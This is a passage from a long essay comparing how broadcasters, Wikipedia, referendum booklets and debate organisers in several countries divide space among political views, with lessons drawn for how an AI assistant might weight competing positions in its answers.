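If a view needs about 40 words to make sense to a newcomer, only the German rule gives all four enough. It does so by giving a view with 5% support the same space as one with 13%, despite the large gap in support. The other German guarantee, the minimum a party needs for its purpose, may suit an assistant better. Each view would get enough words to state its main reason, and support would decide which views get more.

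### France counts politicians, and then commentators

French channels follow *équité* (fairness) in the weeks before the equal-time period of a presidential campaign, dividing time among candidates by two criteria. One is how representative a candidate is, judged by recent election results and opinion polls. The other is the candidate's contribution to the campaign debate, so a newcomer can earn coverage by holding rallies and publishing proposals.

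Outside elections, the president and government get a third of the speaking time that channels give to politicians. Parties share the other two thirds according to their election results, number of elected members, poll ratings and part in national debate. The governing parties also get a share of those two thirds, which gives whoever is in power a large advantage in speaking time.

For years France's broadcasting regulator counted politicians' airtime but largely ignored that of other speakers. Éric Zemmour, a columnist with firm views on immigration, appeared most evenings on the news channel CNews, and none of that time counted towards any political side. The regulator began counting it in September 2021 because Zemmour was plainly preparing to run for president, although his opinions had changed little since August.

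The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked the regulator, now called Arcom, to act against CNews for a lack of pluralism, and Arcom refused. On February 13, 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that Arcom had read the law too narrowly. The court said Arcom had to consider the range of opinion among everyone who took part in programmes, including presenters, commentators and guests, and gave it six months to reconsider the complaint.

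This was a reasonable reading of what pluralism is for, but it took away much of the precision France had gained by timing speakers. Anyone can look up a politician's party, but a commentator may be left-wing on wages and right-wing on crime. In July 2024, Arcom decided not to label each speaker. Its approach, which is close to the British one, is to look for a marked and lasting imbalance, based on the variety of subjects, the diversity of speakers and the range of viewpoints on each subject.

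A developer who only counts words will miss the same kind of bias in an assistant's answers. An answer can give two parties 100 words each and still lean towards one of them in another 100 words of introduction and commentary.

### Wikipedia counts sources

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to cover all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. Editors must disregard how common a view is among the public or themselves. The policy sorts views into three tiers, using tests that the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed in 2003.

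| Tier | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Editors can easily support it from standard reference works | Most of the space |
| Significant minority | Editors can easily name prominent people who hold it | Less space, as one view among others |
| Tiny minority | Neither | None, except perhaps in an article about the view itself |

Wikipedia's due weight policy sets a threshold for including a view in an article, then gives the views that pass it weight in proportion to their support. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't present the flat-Earth idea as a rival theory, though a separate article describes the belief at length. Weight also includes level of detail, placement and choice of pictures, so an editor can't satisfy the policy just by counting words.

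This basis fits factual questions much better than votes do. An editor describing the likely effects of New York's rent freeze would rely on economic research and cite opinion polls only as evidence of what voters want. The policy helps less with the question of whether the city should freeze rents, because research alone can't settle it.

Prominence is also only a rough guide to support. Scholars may discuss a theory for decades mainly to refute it, and few sources record a view common among people who rarely publish. Editors must also decide which sources are reliable. In 2017 they ruled out the *Daily Mail*, one of Britain's best-selling newspapers, for most purposes. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, argued in 2025 that the site should abolish such blacklists because they bias it to the left. Editors respond that they exclude outlets for getting facts wrong and debate each case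 on public pages. A reader who suspects bias can check those pages, whereas most users of an assistant can't find out which sources shaped its account of the majority view.

### The case for proportional weight

Proportional weight divides space by how many people hold each view, so each person counts equally. Equal time gives each view the same space regardless of its support. In Boehmer and colleagues' example of nine people against one, equal time gives the lone dissenter nine times as much space as each of the others.

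Proportional weight is also harder to manipulate, since neither splitting a view nor entering an obscure candidate wins much extra space. Small views take up little space, so broadcasters have less reason to skip a programme altogether than they would under equal time. The BBC could put on a debate in Makerfield without finding equal room for 14 people, though British broadcasters are as free as American ones to skip such programmes.

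However, proportional weight can help strong parties stay strong, because a party with many votes gets more airtime, which may win it more votes. Brazil offers unusually good evidence, because candidates for governor get airtime based on their parties' seats in the first round and equal airtime in the run-off. In a 2011 study, *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes*, the economists Bernardo da Silveira and João de Mello compared how the same pairs of candidates did in the two rounds and found that television time had a large effect on votes.

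The 2018 presidential election seems to point the other way. Geraldo Alckmin, backed by nine parties, got about half of all the airtime, according to Congresso em Foco's *TSE apresenta tempos de rádio e TV de presidenciáveis*, but won less than 5% of the vote. Jair Bolsonaro, with under 30 seconds a block, came first with 46% and won the runoff. But Bolsonaro had a huge social media following, and an attacker stabbed him during the campaign, which brought weeks of news coverage. One unusual race is weaker evidence than a comparison across many races. The election does show how far seats can lag behind public opinion, since Bolsonaro's party had won only one seat in 2014.

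British election results also lag behind public opinion. Reform UK won 15.3% of the vote in England in 2024, and by May 2026 it led the national polls with a little under 30%, according to the Electoral Reform Society (2026). A broadcaster that allocated coverage by the last general election alone would have given the party about half the share its poll support justified.

The same English results show how much the division of time depends on who chooses between the two official measures, votes and seats. The Liberal Democrats won 13.2% of the vote, less than Reform UK, but 65 seats to its 5. If British broadcasters divided time by seats, as Brazil does, the Liberal Democrats would get 13 times as much as Reform UK. Dividing it by votes would give Reform UK slightly more.

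### Can floors and fresher polls fix it?

Using current polls removes most of the lag. Before 2017 Ofcom kept a list of major parties, and Ofcom (2015) left the Greens off it although their average poll rating had risen from 3% to 7% in under three years. Ofcom's *Due impartiality and elections statement* replaced that system, and broadcasters now weigh the evidence themselves. Polls can also mislead, as the 25 people in Makerfield illustrate, and a party can commission flattering ones. An average of several independent polls over a few months largely avoids these problems and is much more current than a two-year-old election result.

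Weighting by polls does less to reduce entrenchment, because coverage affects poll ratings as well as votes. A guaranteed minimum works better for that because it doesn't depend on support, but its size matters. In Brazil, the airtime divided equally among parties gave Avante 19 seconds, enough for a slogan. If a third of all airtime had been divided equally, Avante would have received just over a minute. Brazil drops proportional weight once only two candidates remain, perhaps because equal time is easy to provide at that point and the stakes are highest.

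Neither remedy helps with choosing the basis for weighting views, such as public or expert support, and an assistant usually makes that choice without telling readers. It can make the basis clear in about a dozen words, as in "most voters support this, though most economists doubt it would work." Readers who would have chosen a different basis can then adjust for the one it used.

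## How do official referendum booklets divide their pages?

A referendum booklet is the closest official precedent for an assistant's answer to a contested question. A public body sends every household the same short text, and many people read it just before they vote. In the most common design, officials explain the proposal neutrally, and supporters and opponents then get equal space to argue in their own words. Governments differ on who writes each part and whether anyone checks it.

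| Booklet | Neutral part | Each side's own text | Official check on that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Government's explanation | About 2,500 characters each for the citizens' committee and the government | Government may reject blatant falsehoods |
| California | Attorney General's title, Legislative Analyst's analysis | 500-word argument and 250-word rebuttal | None, but a court can order changes |
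| Australia | Practical voting guide | Up to 2,000 words, from members of parliament | None |
| Oregon | Up to 500 words from a mixed committee, sometimes a citizens' statement | Any number of 325-word arguments, for a fee or signatures | None |
| Ireland since 2001 | Independent commission's explanation | None | Not applicable |
| UK, 1975 | None | One leaflet per campaign, plus a government leaflet for Yes | None |

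### Equal pages beside an unequal vote

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year. A committee that collects enough signatures can propose a constitutional change, called an initiative, or force a vote on a law parliament has passed. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Political Rights* (1976) requires the government to provide a short, objective explanation that takes account of "the opinions of significant minorities". The committee supplies its own arguments, and the government adds arguments for parliament's position. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Behördenkommunikation vor Abstimmungen* (2024), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the courts do not equate objectivity with neutrality.

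Since September 2018, the committee and the government have each had a page and a half, under the layout in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Gestaltungskonzept Erläuterungen des Bundesrates*. Committees previously got one page. Each proposal also has a two-page summary, with facts on the left and arguments on the right. The government's arguments come first in the summary, and the committee's in the longer version. This swap is less fair than it looks, because people in a hurry read only the summary and so always see the government's case first.

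The summary also shows how parliament voted. When the Swiss Federal Council (2018) first used this layout, it gave supporters of an initiative on food standards as much room as the government and included figures showing that the larger chamber had opposed the initiative by 139 votes to 37. Readers could see that equal space didn't mean equal support, but not how the public was divided. The initiative later received about 39% of the public vote, nearly twice its share in that chamber.

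### A wrong number in the neutral part

In February 2016 the Swiss voted on an initiative against the "marriage penalty", which makes some married couples pay more federal tax than unmarried couples in the same position. The government's explanation gave the number of affected two-earner couples as about 80,000. The correct estimate was 454,000. The tax administration had left out two-earner couples with children. Most cantons accepted the initiative, but 50.8% of voters rejected it, a margin of about 55,000 votes.

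The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *1C_315/2018* (2019) annulled the result, the first time a federal vote had been annulled. Swissinfo reported that the judges thought correct information could have changed the outcome. The government had recommended a No, and its low figure made the initiative look like an expensive favour to a small group. According to Swissvotes, a University of Bern database that cites the newspaper NZZ, officials had an updated estimate of 140,000 before the vote but withheld it to avoid unsettling people. The committee later withdrew the initiative, so there was no second vote.

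In December 2024 the court refused to annul an even closer vote. A 2022 pension reform that raised women's retirement age had passed by about 31,000 votes, and officials later found they had overestimated future pension spending. They lowered their estimate for 2033 by 2.5 billion francs, out of roughly 70 billion. In *1C_487/2024* (2024) the judges weighed the size of the error, the great uncertainty of such forecasts, and the disruption of undoing a reform already in force. In the marriage case, the government had presented a rough estimate as an established fact, and the true number was more than five times as large.

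These cases matter for assistants because readers discount a campaigner's figures but have less reason to doubt a neutral summary. A mistake in the summary can also favour one side even when both sides' arguments are the same length. Labelling estimates as estimates and checking the summary more carefully than the rest of the answer would help.

The Swiss chancellery tightened its procedures after errors in several booklets, and the government has promised that specialists will check every editorial change. Late corrections reach few readers, though. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesrat veranlasst Korrektur der Abstimmungserläuterungen* (2018) announced a correction to an online booklet four days before a vote, weeks after people had received the printed version.

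A measure's title can favor one side even when the rest of the text is neutral. In 2018 Californians voted on whether to repeal an increase in the state's fuel tax. The Attorney General, an elected politician, gave the measure a title beginning "Eliminates certain road repair and transportation funding". This was true, but supporters of the repeal would have mentioned the tax first.

### Who corrects the campaigners?

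The California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers to November Ballot* (2026) invited arguments for and against each measure on the November 2026 ballot. If several people apply to write for one side, priority goes first to the measure's proponents or the legislators behind it, then to citizens' associations, and then to individuals. The California Legislature's *Elections Code section 9069* requires the state to send each side the other's argument before rebuttals are due. Each rebuttal appears directly after the argument it answers.

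The California Legislature's *2021 California Code* (2021) requires every page of arguments to carry a notice that they "have not been checked for accuracy by any official agency". The state puts the guide on public display for about three weeks before printing, and during that time a voter can ask a court to remove false or misleading text.

Printing rebuttals beside the arguments is a good idea, because anyone who reads a dubious claim can also read the reply. But it takes more words to refute a claim than to make one. If one side fits ten doubtful claims into a 500-word argument, its opponents have only 25 words to answer each in a 250-word rebuttal, and they may prefer to use that space for something else.

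Australia's referendum booklet has no rebuttals. The Australian Parliament's *Referendum (Machinery Provisions) Act 1984* (1984) provides for distributing arguments for and against each proposed change to the constitution. Members of parliament who voted for the change write the Yes case, and those who voted against it write the No case. In 2023 Australians voted on creating the Voice, a body that would have advised parliament and government on Indigenous affairs. The two cases ran on facing pages. The head of the Australian Electoral Commission (2023) described it as "just a post box", and the commission told Crikey that it had no part in checking the cases.

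The No case quoted Greg Craven, a constitutional lawyer, criticising an earlier stage of the proposal. Craven supported the Voice and demanded that the No side remove the quotation, but the commission had no power to take it out. In InDaily's *How do the voice referendum ‘yes’ and ‘no’ cases stack up?* (2023), three law experts checked both cases as the booklets reached letterboxes. Such checks help people who look for them, but 12.5 million households were sent the booklet without them.

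The Swiss government can amend or reject committee text that is defamatory, blatantly false or too long. This keeps out the worst falsehoods, but the government usually opposes the initiatives, so it is editing its opponents' arguments. Limiting this power to blatant falsehoods reduces the danger of bias but also lets more ordinary exaggeration through.

An AI assistant has less excuse for passing on false claims than a body that only distributes the campaigns' text, because the assistant writes both cases itself. It can report a campaign's main argument and correct any false figure in it. But corrections won't remove every kind of unfairness. The Australian No case included the slogan "If you don't know, vote no", which contains no factual claim to check and may have been its most effective line.

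### When a side has no author

In 1967 Australians voted on letting the federal parliament make laws for Aboriginal people and on counting them in the population. No member of parliament had voted against the change, so the official booklet included no argument against it. About 91% of voters said Yes, but some 527,000 people still voted No.

On the same day, Australia voted on whether to break the constitutional link between the sizes of its two houses of parliament. The main parties supported this change too, but a small group of members opposed it, which allowed them to publish a full No case. About 60% of voters rejected the change. If the booklet had divided its pages by votes in parliament, the winning side would have had almost no space.

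When one side of a ballot measure has no argument, California invites any voter to write one. California Legislature rules allow up to 500 words. If nobody volunteers, the guide includes a notice that no argument was received.

Ireland gave the job of writing the arguments to officials. After the 1995 ruling against spending public money on one side, a 1998 law created an independent Referendum Commission to explain each proposal and set out the arguments for and against it, fairly to all interests. In June 2001 the Commission had to write a case against removing the death penalty from the constitution, although Ireland had already abolished it in law and hardly any politician wanted it back.

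That December, parliament removed the duty to present arguments. Ministers said official lists of points for and against had confused voters more than they helped. Critics suspected the government wanted an easier second vote on the Nice treaty, which voters approved in 2002. Both explanations may be right. Since then, an official body has explained what a proposal would change and left the arguing to campaigners.

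An assistant asked for both sides of a question has the same task the Irish commission had between 1998 and 2001. It can always write a case for a position that few people defend, but giving that position half the space may mislead readers. Dropping the arguments altogether, as Ireland did, would leave many users without what they asked for, so it is better to state how opinion divides. Even Ireland's death penalty referendum needed an opposing case, since 38% voted No.

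### How small can a significant minority be?

Some constitutional changes in Switzerland go to a vote automatically, without a signature drive, so there is no committee to write a page for the booklet. A 2017 proposal would have given a page to party groups in which most members voted against such a change in parliament. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, argued against counting votes in this way in *Parlamentarische Minderheitsmeinungen in den Abstimmungserläuterungen* (2019). A party might say little in the debate, vote No for tactical reasons and still get a page, while someone with a substantial objection but no majority in their own party would get nothing. The government chose instead to summarise the debate and give minority views more prominence in the summary.

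The same report describes how the cantons, Switzerland's states, interpret "significant minority" for their own booklets. Zurich usually requires 8 to 12 votes in its 180-seat parliament, or roughly 4 to 7%. The parliament's leadership has accepted two votes, about 1%, when a public fight looked likely. Bern sets no number, but its booklet is supposed to include every weighty argument, even one with few votes behind it. The booklet presents arguments for and against in two columns.

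Bern's approach is more useful to someone trying to decide, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on how many members of parliament repeat it. Zurich's is easier to check. An assistant that followed Bern would need to judge which arguments carry weight, and its developer could quietly bias answers through that judgement. Zurich's practice also sensibly admits smaller groups when a question is more contested, which a fixed threshold doesn't do.

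### Extra pages for money and for the government

Anyone can place an argument of up to 325 words on a state measure in Oregon's pamphlet by paying $1,200 or collecting 500 signatures. The number of arguments is unlimited, so a campaign with $12,000 can buy ten, totalling 3,250 words. This system allows more arguments than California's, which prints one per side, but it makes money the basis for dividing space. The arguments also may not be sincere. In 2004 an opponent of a ban on same-sex marriage bought space among the arguments in favour and used it for satire by an invented "Traditional Prejudices Coalition".

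Oregon's neutral explanation has a better design. Two supporters and two opponents of the measure write it with a fifth person, whom the four normally choose. Each side can therefore object to a slanted sentence before the booklet goes to print.

In 1975 British households received three leaflets about staying in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Yes and No campaigns wrote one each, and the government sent another recommending Yes. Two of the three leaflets therefore supported Yes, which was roughly proportional to the 67% Yes vote, but only by coincidence, since nobody knew the result in advance. The government's official status probably mattered more than the extra pages. Before the 2016 referendum the government again sent every household its own leaflet, which recommended remaining in the European Union. A separate guide from the Electoral Commission gave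 one page to each lead campaign.

An assistant whose introduction or commentary leans towards one side has in effect added a government leaflet.

### Two columns for more than two positions

A Yes-or-No ballot can hide disagreement within each camp. Lidia Thorpe, an Aboriginal senator, opposed the Voice because she wanted a treaty and thought an advisory body would have no real power. The official No case was mainly that the Voice would be legally risky and divisive. Under the Australian rules, a majority of the members who voted No and wanted to present a case had to authorise the text, so a minority within the No side had no right to any of the No case's 2,000 words.

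Swiss voters can choose a third position, but only if parliament adopts it as a counter-proposal and puts it on the ballot beside an initiative. Since 1987, voters have been able to approve both proposals and say which they prefer if both pass.

California holds separate votes on competing measures. In 2026, Proposition 40 proposed a one-time tax on people with more than $1 billion in assets, and Proposition 42 would have prohibited new taxes on personal property, including ones on the same ballot. Each measure had its own arguments for and against. Opponents of the wealth tax could argue against Proposition 40 and for Proposition 42, and its supporters could do the reverse, so neither side got extra space.

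An assistant can use as many columns as the question needs. If it spent 100 of 300 words on a neutral explanation, it could give four views 50 words each. An unfamiliar view may need about 40 words, so six views, at 33 words each, might not get enough space.

### Do voters learn from these texts?

There is less evidence than the number of booklets would suggest. According to higgs' *Was taugt das Abstimmungsbüchlein?* (2018), a University of Bern study found that people understood the Swiss booklet less well than information on other platforms and rated it more critically, while explanatory videos did best. The article appeared as the redesigned booklet was first arriving in homes, so the criticism presumably applies to the old layout.

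Oregon has tested this more directly through its Citizens' Initiative Review, which brings together about two dozen voters, chosen at random to resemble the electorate, to study one measure for several days. They question campaigners and experts, then write a page of key findings and arguments for each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet. In 2010, 21 of the 24 members of one panel opposed Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers.

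Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues randomly assigned several hundred Oregon voters to read the panel's statement, other official material or nothing relevant (*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, 2018). Those who read the statement knew more about the measure. About 40% of them intended to vote for it, compared with roughly two thirds of the others. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, which suggests that many voters did not read the statement or gave it less attention than people in an experiment do.

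The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from better knowledge, because the statement also revealed how lopsided the panel's split was. Some readers may have reasonably decided to trust 21 people who had spent days on the subject, so a summary that reports such a split influences people as well as informing them.

Knowing who supports a proposal can help even people who know little else about it. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance reform measures. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters leaving polling places in Los Angeles County. Poorly informed voters who knew which measures the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed ones. The survey was small and couldn't prove that this knowledge caused the similarity, but it supports the practice of naming the people who sign each argument.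 AI assistants tend to write "supporters argue" and "critics say" without naming who they are.

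## Who is admitted to election debates, and who decides?

A television debate has room for fewer candidates than the ballot lists, so organisers usually admit only those who pass a threshold and give them about equal time. A candidate just above the threshold gets nearly as much time as the front-runner, while one just below it gets none, so candidates often challenge their exclusion in court.

### Perot and the 15% rule

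The two main American parties set up the Commission on Presidential Debates (CPD), a private non-profit, in 1987. It staged every general-election debate between presidential candidates from 1988 to 2020. At first it assessed whether a candidate had a "realistic chance" of winning, according to Ballotpedia's *Commission on Presidential Debates*. This test left a great deal to the CPD's judgement.

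Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire running as an independent, led some national polls in June 1992, quit the race in July and came back in October with less than 10% support. The Commission on Presidential Debates (CPD) invited him anyway, and he won 19% of the vote. When he ran again in 1996, the CPD decided he had no realistic chance of winning and left him out, and he won 8%.

The CPD then replaced its judgement with tests anyone could check. Since 2000 a candidate has had to be constitutionally eligible, appear on the ballot in enough states to be able to win, and average at least 15% in five national polls. Perot, the only outsider the CPD ever admitted, would have failed the polling test in October 1992.

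In 2000, five third-party candidates passed the first two tests, but none reached the 15% polling threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *Are the presidential debates rigged in favor of major party candidates?* John Anderson, an independent, met the same 15% standard in 1980, when the League of Women Voters ran the debates, so the article is wrong that no outsider has met the threshold since televised debates began in 1960.

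### Why turn anyone away?

Anderson's debate is also the best evidence for limiting the number of candidates on stage. President Jimmy Carter refused to take part alongside him, so Anderson debated only Ronald Reagan, and voters did not see Carter and Reagan, the two leading candidates, together until a week before the election. One reason the Commission on Presidential Debates gives for its threshold is that leading candidates may decline to take part if it invites candidates with very little support. This concern is realistic, but acting on it lets the leading candidates veto their competition.

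A small stage also allows more depth. Two candidates can each speak for about 45 minutes of a 90-minute debate. If all five outsiders who passed the first two tests in 2000 had joined, each of the seven candidates would have had less than 13 minutes. A moderator can follow up more than once with a candidate who has 45 minutes, but candidates with 13 can mostly recite prepared lines. Voters who will choose between two or three plausible presidents learn more from hearing those people answer one another than from hearing everyone briefly.

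These are good reasons for a threshold, but they don't show that it should be 15%. In September 2016 the Libertarian Gary Johnson averaged about 8% in the CPD's polls, and Jill Stein of the Green Party about 3%. A 5% threshold would have added only Johnson, leaving each of three candidates half an hour. Johnson finished with 3% of the vote, which suggests that autumn polls overstate support for outsiders, but his support could also have fallen because voters give up on candidates they never see in the main debates.

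### Objective doesn't have to mean fair

American law restricts what companies and non-profits can give to candidates, and a place in a televised debate is a valuable gift. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces those limits, allows such debates if the organiser chooses participants by "pre-established objective criteria" (FEC, 2015). In a general election, nomination by a particular party can't be the only objective criterion.

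The U.S. Constitution is less strict and lets a public broadcaster exclude a candidate who is on the ballot, as long as the exclusion is reasonable and has nothing to do with the candidate's opinions. In 1992 Arkansas's state-owned broadcaster left Ralph Forbes, an independent who had qualified for the ballot, out of a debate for a seat in Congress. The staff had no written criteria and judged that he was not a serious candidate. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion under this standard in *Arkansas Educational Television Commission, Petitioner v. Ralph P. Forbes* (1998).

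The majority worried that giving candidates a right to take part would lead to fewer debates. Nebraska's public broadcaster had already cancelled a Senate debate in 1996 after a lower court sided with Forbes. But Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, had a good point about unwritten standards. Two years before the station excluded him, Forbes had won almost 47% of the statewide vote in a Republican primary for lieutenant governor. A station with no written criteria can dismiss a candidate with that much support as fringe, and nobody can show that it broke its own rules.

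Written criteria fix that problem, but they can still favour the established parties. Level the Playing Field, a group that promotes independent candidates, argued that the 15% rule favoured them, and the Green and Libertarian parties joined its case. One of its experts estimated that an independent needs at least 60% name recognition, and probably 80%, to reach 15% in the polls. Another estimated that a campaign that could get there by September would cost about $266 million.

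The FEC replied that money and name recognition aren't all that matters, and that candidates can get free news coverage. It also cited a 2016 poll in which 63% of registered voters had heard of Johnson and 59% had heard of Stein. The poll helps the FEC's case less than it seems to, because Johnson passed the 60% mark and still polled at about half the threshold.

In *Level the Playing Field v. FEC* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided that it didn't need to settle whether the experts were right. A threshold, the judges wrote, "does not become 'subjective' merely because it is difficult to reach". That is a correct reading of "objective", since any two people with the same five polls would admit the same candidates, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the rule is unfair. Two FEC commissioners, Ann Ravel and Ellen Weintraub, had made that complaint in 2015, in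 a statement quoted by the advocacy site IVN. They wrote that since the CPD adopted the rule, "only the two major party candidates have appeared in the debates". They thought the CPD had used polling to do what the regulations forbid it to do by party label alone.

### How often does a poll get the answer wrong?

A poll of 1,000 people is a blunt instrument for separating 14% from 15%. If true support is p and n people answer, the standard error, which measures how far results typically stray by chance, is

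√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a candidate's true support is 14%, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A 15% threshold is one point, or 0.91 standard errors, above that support, so the poll will put the candidate at or above the threshold about 18% of the time. Averaging five such polls is equivalent to polling 5,000 people. This lowers the standard error to 0.49 points, which puts the threshold about two standard errors away and reduces the chance of reaching it to 2%.

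| True support | At least 15% in one poll | Average of five polls at least 15% | At least 15% in any four of 20 polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 14% | 18% | 2% | 50% |
| 15% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 16% | 81% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The last column matters because of what happened in 2024. The Commission on Presidential Debates (2023) had announced three presidential debates for that autumn, but in May Joe Biden and Donald Trump bypassed it and agreed to debate on CNN in June and on ABC in September. CNN required candidates to be on enough state ballots to win and to reach 15% in four separate polls that met its standards. Polls in which a candidate fell short did not count against them. Under a rule like that, a candidate with 14% support has an even chance of getting in if 20 polls qualify and about a 9% chance if ten do, so entry depends partly on how many qualifying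 polls are conducted.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., running as an independent, had three of the four qualifying polls he needed for CNN's June debate, but by CNN's count he was on the ballot in only six states, worth 89 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win. Kennedy objected that no state had yet certified Biden or Trump either, because their parties had not formally nominated them. CNN treated both as certain to qualify, which was a safe prediction. But the ballot test was much harder for an independent to pass in June than in September, when the Commission on Presidential Debates would have applied it. The June date came out of talks between the networks and the two leading campaigns, and Biden's team had said openly that it wanted a one-on-one debate.

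The figures in the table account only for sampling error. Pollsters can also all make the same mistake, such as leaving a third candidate's name out of the question, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all five share. Many pollsters also round to whole numbers, so 14.5% becomes 15%, which raises the 14% candidate's chance of reaching 15% in a single poll to about a third. An AI assistant that drops views below some level of support will have the same problems, and a view could appear in its answers one week and not the next without anyone changing their mind.

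### Canada's Greens lose their place on the day

Canada has a public body for the job, the Leaders' Debates Commission, and in 2025 it used three tests instead of one. Leaders’ Debates Commission's *Party leaders that meet participation criteria for the Leaders’ Debates* (2025) explains that a party had to pass any two:

- It had a member of parliament who was elected under its banner.
- It averaged at least 4% in national polls 28 days before the election.
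- It had endorsed candidates in at least 90% of the country's 343 districts by the same date.

Letting parties qualify in different ways suits a country with different kinds of parties. The Bloc Québécois runs only in Quebec and could never pass the third test, but it had seats and enough support. The Greens polled under 4%, but they had seats and submitted a list of 343 endorsed candidates on March 31, the last possible day. The commission invited the party the next day.

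Nominations closed a week later with 232 Greens confirmed, 77 short of the 309 needed to reach 90%. Jonathan Pedneault, the party's co-leader, told Radio-Canada that the party had strategically chosen not to run in some districts, especially where the Conservatives had a better chance of winning than the Greens. A party spokesperson told the Globe and Mail that the rules had always given the party "some strategic wiggle room". On April 16, hours before the French-language debate, the Leaders' Debates Commission (2025) withdrew the party's invitation.

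The Greens had a strong case on the wording. The published criteria required a list of endorsed candidates and expressly did not require proof of nomination. The party said that everyone on the list had meant to run when it submitted the names. The commission didn't find otherwise, but it reasoned that the test was meant to measure whether a party offered voters a choice nationwide, and that a party that deliberately cut its slate no longer met the rule's intention.

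That is a sensible account of the test's purpose, but it conflicts with the idea of fixing criteria in advance. Pedneault called the removal "undemocratic" and pointed out that it came seven days after the final candidate list (The Canadian Press, *Green Party co-leader says removal from leaders’ debates is ‘undemocratic’*, 2025). The commission could have avoided the dispute by making its invitations conditional on the official list, which came out a week before the first debate.

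### German courts ask who else is on stage

German broadcasters set no fixed percentage for admission to debates, but public ones must respect graded equality, as they do with free election spots. Sahra Wagenknecht's party, BSW, tested this approach as soon as it split from the Left party in 2024, because it had no earlier election results.

For a debate three days before the June 2024 European election, the public broadcaster WDR invited seven parties that already had members of the European Parliament, arguing that the programme would review the previous five years. A Cologne court accepted this, but the appeal court ordered WDR to invite BSW (Braun, 2024, *WDR must invite new “Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht” party*). The judges found that reviewing the past was not the programme's main purpose and that BSW was no less relevant than the smaller parties invited. For a party in its first European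 election, they gave particular weight to polls, and BSW went on to win six seats.

On February 5, 2025, shortly before Germany's national election, two courts reached opposite decisions on whether broadcasters had to include the party BSW in election debates. Etteldorf (2025), in *Administrative courts rule on access to public broadcasters' election debates*, attributes the difference to the programmes. The national broadcaster ARD had invited only the four strongest parties, all polling well above 10%, whose leaders had a reasonable chance of becoming chancellor. The Cologne court let ARD exclude BSW, which was polling at 4 to 6%. The regional broadcaster SWR had invited the same four parties and the Free Democrats (FDP), who were also at 4 to 6%. The court in Baden-Württemberg ordered SWR to add BSW because it had admitted one party at that level and refused another.

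SWR had a reason to prefer the FDP, which had won 11.4% at the previous national election. But the court thought current polls and the 2024 European election results, in which BSW beat the FDP by 6.2% to 5.2%, were better evidence. The principle does not always protect small parties. In September 2024 another court let the broadcaster rbb drop the FDP from a programme about the Brandenburg state election (Etteldorf, 2024, *Court rejects party's request to participate in public broadcaster's election programme*).

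A useful check on any threshold is whether it separates parties with similar support. ARD's threshold fell in a wide gap between the fourth party and the rest, so a polling error of a point or two couldn't have changed the guest list. SWR's threshold separated two parties that were indistinguishable in the polls. The German approach also ties the threshold to the question being debated. "Who could be the next chancellor?" has fewer plausible answers than "What do the parties want?", so an assistant asked the first question can reasonably name fewer people. The drawback is that broadcasters may get little notice. WDR learned who its guests were the day before the broadcast.

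### A threshold made of software

The Wahl-O-Mat is a free online tool run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). Users agree or disagree with 38 statements and see how closely each party matches them. In 2002 it covered only parties that were in parliament or polling above 3%, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. The threshold formally ended in 2009, when the tool opened to any party on the ballot. All 41 took part for the 2019 European election, according to bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019).

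But the results page could compare a user with only eight parties at a time, and users had to pick the eight before they saw any scores. Users would probably not pick a party they had never heard of, even if it was their closest match. Volt, a small pro-European party, sued. Six days before the election, the Cologne court ordered bpb to stop offering the tool in that form, and the agency switched it off.

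The same court had approved the eight-party limit in 2011. Bäcker (2020), in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, explains why it changed its mind. The judges now thought the limit disadvantaged lesser-known parties in practice, even though it applied to every party equally. Letting users go back and choose another eight didn't solve the problem, because they still had to choose without knowing the scores. The limit also worked against the tool's purpose of getting people to look at what the parties offered.

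Stefan Marschall, a political scientist whose team helps develop the Wahl-O-Mat, defended it in Ddorf-Aktuell's *HHU-Professor bedauert Abschaltung des Wahl-O-Mat*. He correctly argued that no party was preselected, users were free to choose, and small parties got a platform they rarely have elsewhere. But a user would have needed six rounds to see all 41 parties, and the people who would have gained most from doing so had no way of knowing they would.

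The agency had told the court that it couldn't change the software in time. A month later, in bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom of information request, it explained that by "technically" it had meant educationally. It had designed the tool to inform people and feared that a full ranking would look like voting advice. The agency settled with Volt and promised to change the design. That summer it added a comparison with all parties at once.

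Assistants have similar design limits. If an assistant gives three views and offers more on request, the other views are available in the same sense that Volt was. Users can ask for a view by name only if they already know it exists, so this design creates a hidden threshold, as a short answer does.

### Support that comes from being seen

The most serious objection to polling thresholds is that they are circular, because a candidate needs exposure to win the support that would qualify them for it. Proportional weight has a milder form of this problem, because it still gives small parties some time. New Statesman (2015) made the point about Britain's Greens, whom Ofcom had left off its list of major parties. A place on the list would have brought publicity, which could have raised their support in the polls.

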